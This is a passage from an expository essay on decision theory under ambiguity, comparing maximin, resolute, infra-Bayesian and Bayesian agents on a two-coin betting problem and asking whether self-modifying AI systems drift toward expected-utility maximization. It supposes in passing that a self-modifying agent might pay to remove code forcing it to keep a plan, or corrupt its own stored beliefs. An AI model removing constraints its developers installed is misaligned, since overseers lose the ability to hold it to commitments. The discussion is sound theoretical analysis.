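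In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way to avoid the reversal. His resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently without the plan. A resolute MEU agent accepts the bet after seeing the fair coin, so it already has what the other agent would pay for. The objection is that it would refuse the same bet on the same coin if it had no earlier plan to accept.

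An agent could instead edit its beliefs until the plan looked best. After the fair coin landed heads, it would have to delete every bias below 0.455, and after tails, every bias above 0.545, although the fair coin carries no information about the other coin. Al-Najjar and Weinstein count the ability to deform one's beliefs at will among the absurd consequences of treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. A program with access to its own memory could do this, but it would corrupt its estimate of the other coin's bias to get an action it could simply have planned.

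An infra-Bayesian agent keeps account of what its plan would have earned if the news had been different. After the fair coin lands heads, it compares

$$\min_p\big[\tfrac12v_H(p)+\tfrac12v_T(p)\big]=5,\qquad \min_p\big[\tfrac12v_T(p)\big]=-3,$$

where $v_H$ and $v_T$ are the values in cents of the heads and tails bets. Accepting is worth 5 and refusing −3, so it accepts. This assumes that it would have accepted the tails bet too. Had it planned to refuse that one, accepting the heads bet would be worth −3 and refusing it 0. The agent therefore has to choose its policy for both cases together, and after that it has no reason to depart from it.

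| Agent | Value of the two-coin offer in advance | Pays for a rewrite? | After the fair coin lands | Heads bet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEU, doesn't foresee its refusal | 5 | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| MEU, foresees its refusal | 0, or 5 with a rewrite | Up to 5 cents | Refuses unless rewritten | Refuses |
| MEU with a rectangular set | 0 | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute MEU, or infra-Bayesian | 5 | No | Accepts | Refuses |
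| Bayesian with even odds | 5 | No | Accepts | Accepts |

### Whether losses push agents towards expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems would come to behave as expected-utility maximizers. He reasoned that inconsistent preferences waste resources, and that a system able to notice the waste and change itself would do so to avoid it.

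An MEU agent that updates prior by prior and doesn't look ahead can waste resources, for instance by paying twice to end up with the bet it started with. Planning ahead is enough to prevent this. A plan that loses money in every outcome has a lower worst case than refusing every trade, so an agent that picks its plan by MEU and follows it will never choose such a plan. Omohundro's argument therefore gives the agent a reason to stop reversing its plans, but not to adopt a single prior.

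The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the general argument fails. In its simple form, that argument holds that agents can avoid exploitation only if they act as though they maximize expected utility, and that advanced AI will avoid exploitation.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley gives a concrete way for an agent to escape exploitation without ranking every pair of options. Suppose it prefers A to a slightly worse version, A-minus, and can't rank B against either. It might swap A for B and then B for A-minus, and end up worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Sami Petersen formalizes a rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). These rules help an agent that follows Bewley's unanimity rule, but an MEU agent ranks every pair, so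 it needs the other protection, keeping to its plan.

Both protections require the agent to remember something about its past. The same issue arises for *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a forum essay that describes an ambiguity-averse method of choice and invites readers to try to extract money from it. An agent that uses a record of its earlier choices can refuse the last step of a money pump, but its choices then depend on more than the consequences still open to it.

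Pettigrew thinks money pumps prove little either way, because they show a rule doing badly in one specially chosen sequence of choices and ignore how it does elsewhere. His own test is harder on agents that can't rank every pair of options. When several options are permissible, he picks among them with a tie-breaker unrelated to the payoffs. In the cases he plots, the midpoint rule then does better in expectation under every distribution in the agent's set. So an agent that nobody can exploit may still have reason to become a Bayesian.

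### Foresight, timing and outside pressure

An agent that doesn't foresee its refusal values the two-coin offer at 5 cents and sees nothing to fix. It might discover the problem later from a log of bets it planned to take and then refused.

An agent with foresight also has to install the rewrite before the fair coin lands, because after heads it values accepting at −6 cents and would no longer install it. If it had installed code that merely forces it to accept, it would then pay up to 6 cents to remove that code, and a self-modifying agent may well be able to remove it. A lasting rewrite has to change how the successor values its options, so that it wants to accept at that point. Otherwise someone else, such as a developer who locks the code, has to hold the agent to its plan.

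Whether the rewrite is worthwhile depends on which problems the agent is likely to face. If it costs 2 cents, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a two-coin problem exceeds 40 percent. Opponents who know how the agent updates would make such problems more common. But competition needn't favour the even-odds Bayesian. When offered only a bet on heads, the Bayesian gains an average of 5 cents per bet if the coin is fair and loses 6 if the chance of heads is 0.4, while the MEU agent breaks even in both cases.

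As far as is known, nobody has given an AI system the chance to rewrite its attitude to unknown odds and recorded what it did. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on people, in which taking Raiffa's hedge bound subjects to the result of a coin toss. Kuzmics and colleagues, who ran it, conclude that clarifying the problem moves choices towards those that fit models of ambiguity aversion, whether or not a single prior could also explain them. An MEU agent that plans ahead would take the hedge when it was offered and the known odds otherwise, but a Bayesian would also have preferred the hedge, which won slightly more often than the known odds.

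The two-coin problem would be a sharper test for language models that act as agents. Before the fair coin lands, an experimenter could offer the model a chance to bind itself for the equivalent of 3 cents, and separately offer it the heads bet alone. Of the agents in the table, only an MEU agent that expects to reverse itself would pay to bind itself. A resolute agent and an even-odds Bayesian would both decline to pay and then accept the bet the fair coin picked, but only the Bayesian would take the heads bet alone.
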